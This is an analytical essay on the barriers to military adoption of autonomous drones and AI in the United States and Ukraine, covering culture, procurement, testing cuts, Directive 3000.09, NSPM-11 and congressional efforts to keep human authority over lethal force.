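| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Persists at first, then gives way | Will |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices split the purchase of one Replicator drone | Speeds up | Will and skill |
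| Political obstacles | Congress kept the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall | Will |
| Industrial limits | American drone makers depend on Chinese batteries and minerals | Output rises, but the worst shortages remain | Supply |
| Testing | A Navy drone helicopter flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Speeds up, but commanders still demand a minimum of safety | Reliability and will |
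| Integration | Units need training, spare parts and airspace rules | Can still take months or years | Skill |
| Human oversight | Commanders must approve the use of weapons | Approval gets faster, but people keep the authority | Will |

A single programme can run into several of these barriers. One is a lack of will. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, dismissed calls for more uncrewed aircraft, saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." But the Army was also pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow drone, which had technical limits that greater enthusiasm would not have fixed. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed.

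The Army nevertheless kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that rewarded persistence and reports of success; Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the idea. Service culture can therefore prolong a bad uncrewed programme as well as hold back a good one.

Recent American reforms have mostly addressed the willingness to automate. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon spent 18 months removing barriers to AI that it could remove without a change in the law, but it still lacks the policies, workforce and infrastructure to use AI widely. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, calls the American problem institutional, not technological. This is plausible for software but fits drones less well, because institutional reform would not supply motors and batteries that American factories cannot yet make.

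Office software has met much less resistance than weapons. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, opened 54 days after the order to launch it and had 1.7 million users by August 2026, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). The platform needed no new factory and did not threaten any squadron. Its rapid spread is weak evidence of how quickly officers would let software choose targets.

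### American policy before and after 2022

If foreign threats remove brakes, American rules should have loosened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, whichever party was in power. Eleven months later, the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon cited changes in the security environment, new technology and changes in the department's structure, but left the core of the policy unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "doesn't change the approval requirements". The revision did loosen the rules in a limited way, by adding an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

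The threat had a clearer effect on procurement. Hicks announced Replicator seven months after the revision and justified it by pointing to China. Under President Biden, the Pentagon bought more uncrewed systems and kept its requirement for senior review.

In President Trump's second term, officials targeted the controls themselves. Steckler reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office's staff cut by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. In 2026 Trump used NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI and national security, to order an update of the directive. The growing threat is one possible explanation, but there are at least three others.

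**A change of government** fits the timing best, but analysts disagree about how much Trump's memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, found "more continuity than change" in the actual policy and said people already expected the directive to be updated. Horowitz worked on the earlier policy and may be inclined to see it surviving. But the two readings are compatible if the memorandum changed the priorities more than the rules. The cuts to testing are much harder to describe as continuity.

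Better and cheaper technology would have attracted any government. According to Steckler, a US intelligence official said that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets staff could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These gains help explain why the Pentagon wanted more AI, but not why it cut the staff who check whether new weapons work.

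**Industry lobbying** may also have played a part. Venture capitalists put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier, so many companies and investors would profit from faster approvals. This gives them a motive to lobby, but it doesn't show that they changed the rules. Companies have also acted as brakes. Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, though it lifted its ban on AI for weapons in 2025.

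The American record therefore only weakly supports the idea that a growing threat is enough to remove the brakes. The idea could still be right, because a threat may take years to affect policy, and worry about China may have made the new government more impatient with controls.

### Ukraine under the same president

Ukraine is a better test in one respect. Volodymyr Zelensky was president before and after the full-scale invasion, so a change of government cannot explain what happened there.

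An analyst told Steckler that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small attack drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. Demand from the front overcame their doubts. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an uncrewed system. Later, the fastest approval took two weeks. Zelensky created the separate drone branch during the war.

Cheap technology made the faster approvals less risky. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, and a soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that goes wrong. An army could not do that with a large combat jet.

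Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. Steckler attributes this to reliability, since people still outperform the available autonomous systems. The war removed much of the resistance to drones, but Ukraine still relies on people for most of the flying. Because it is short of soldiers, Ukraine has a strong reason to use autonomous software if it improves enough.

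### Brakes that held or grew

Some brakes have held during combat. During the US Navy's battles with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, a warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. War made the captain more cautious because a failure could have endangered the crew. American commanders also tightened their control of Patriot batteries during the 2003 Iraq war, after a battery shot down a British jet.

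The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, but by July Just Security had found no reports that US forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The absence of reports is only moderate evidence of restraint, because the Pentagon had not directly denied using such weapons. If there was restraint, the reports don't show whether it came from rules, officers' caution or unreliable software. The war was also not the kind of total war in which Steckler expects political resistance to collapse.

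Senior officers have also kept objecting in public. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) appeared three months into the war. Steckler reports that Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who commands the Army's special operations forces, told senators that month that AI "is not a replacement for human decision-making".

The clearest attempt to strengthen a brake as pressure rose is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026, which would write senior review into law. The bill drew on several proposals, including a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that was meant to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that Senators Adam Schiff and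 Elissa Slotkin had introduced their own bills.

The breakdown of trust between Congress and the White House over AI that Horowitz describes probably helps explain why legislators acted when they did. A president who pushes hard against controls can prompt legislators to defend them. So far, however, legislators have only proposed to strengthen this brake. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such limits in the final defence act.

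The draft's ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons has longer-standing support, since members of both parties had sought one in 2023. Competition may put less pressure on this limit because an accidental nuclear launch would be a disaster for both sides. A government might see an advantage in a drone that fires a second sooner but none in letting software start a nuclear war.

### Rivals as a domestic argument

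Leaders can also invoke foreign rivals to win an argument against officials at home. The White House memorandum says earlier administrations slowed AI with bureaucracy while competitors deployed it "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force likewise said it would not tolerate slow officials while the danger was growing fast (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

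People can cite the same rivals to argue for opposite conclusions. The Senate Appropriations Committee cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when it argued for steady annual funding instead of one-off money. Senator Gallego likewise defended weapons reviews as a way to keep American forces effective against their enemies.

Outsiders often cannot check these claims. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* quotes Carlos Perez, a security specialist, as saying that Americans have "limited visibility" into China's unreleased models and that the gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. This uncertainty lets a leader who wants to remove a review stress the higher estimate of China's abilities, while an opponent stresses the lower one.

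A leader's argument that a rival makes a change necessary can be convenient and still be true. One test is whether the change would help against that rival. Buying more drone interceptors might. Cutting the Pentagon's testing office is harder to justify this way, because an enemy benefits if American weapons fail in combat, as two former heads of the office warned. It also helps to know whether the leader wanted the change before the threat appeared.

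### How one country's brake affects another

A brake in one country can reduce the pressure on another to automate. If Chinese commanders believe that American drones wait for a person's approval, they can more safely keep people involved in their own decisions. If they believe the Americans have removed that step, a Chinese officer who needs a minute to approve a shot may seem dangerously slow. Steckler warns that carelessly handing lethal decisions to machines could create "a race to the bottom" and make conflict more likely.

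A government that most wants to be the only one with autonomous weapons may see its opponent's restraint as an opening and speed up. Whether restraint slows a rival down or speeds it up, the rival has to know about it. A drone programmed to wait for approval can look identical to one that can fire without it, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. A public law is easier to see than an internal procedure, but foreign intelligence officers would still struggle to confirm that units obeyed it in war. Likewise, Chinese restraint that American officials cannot observe will not reassure them if they believe Chinese forces ignore human oversight.
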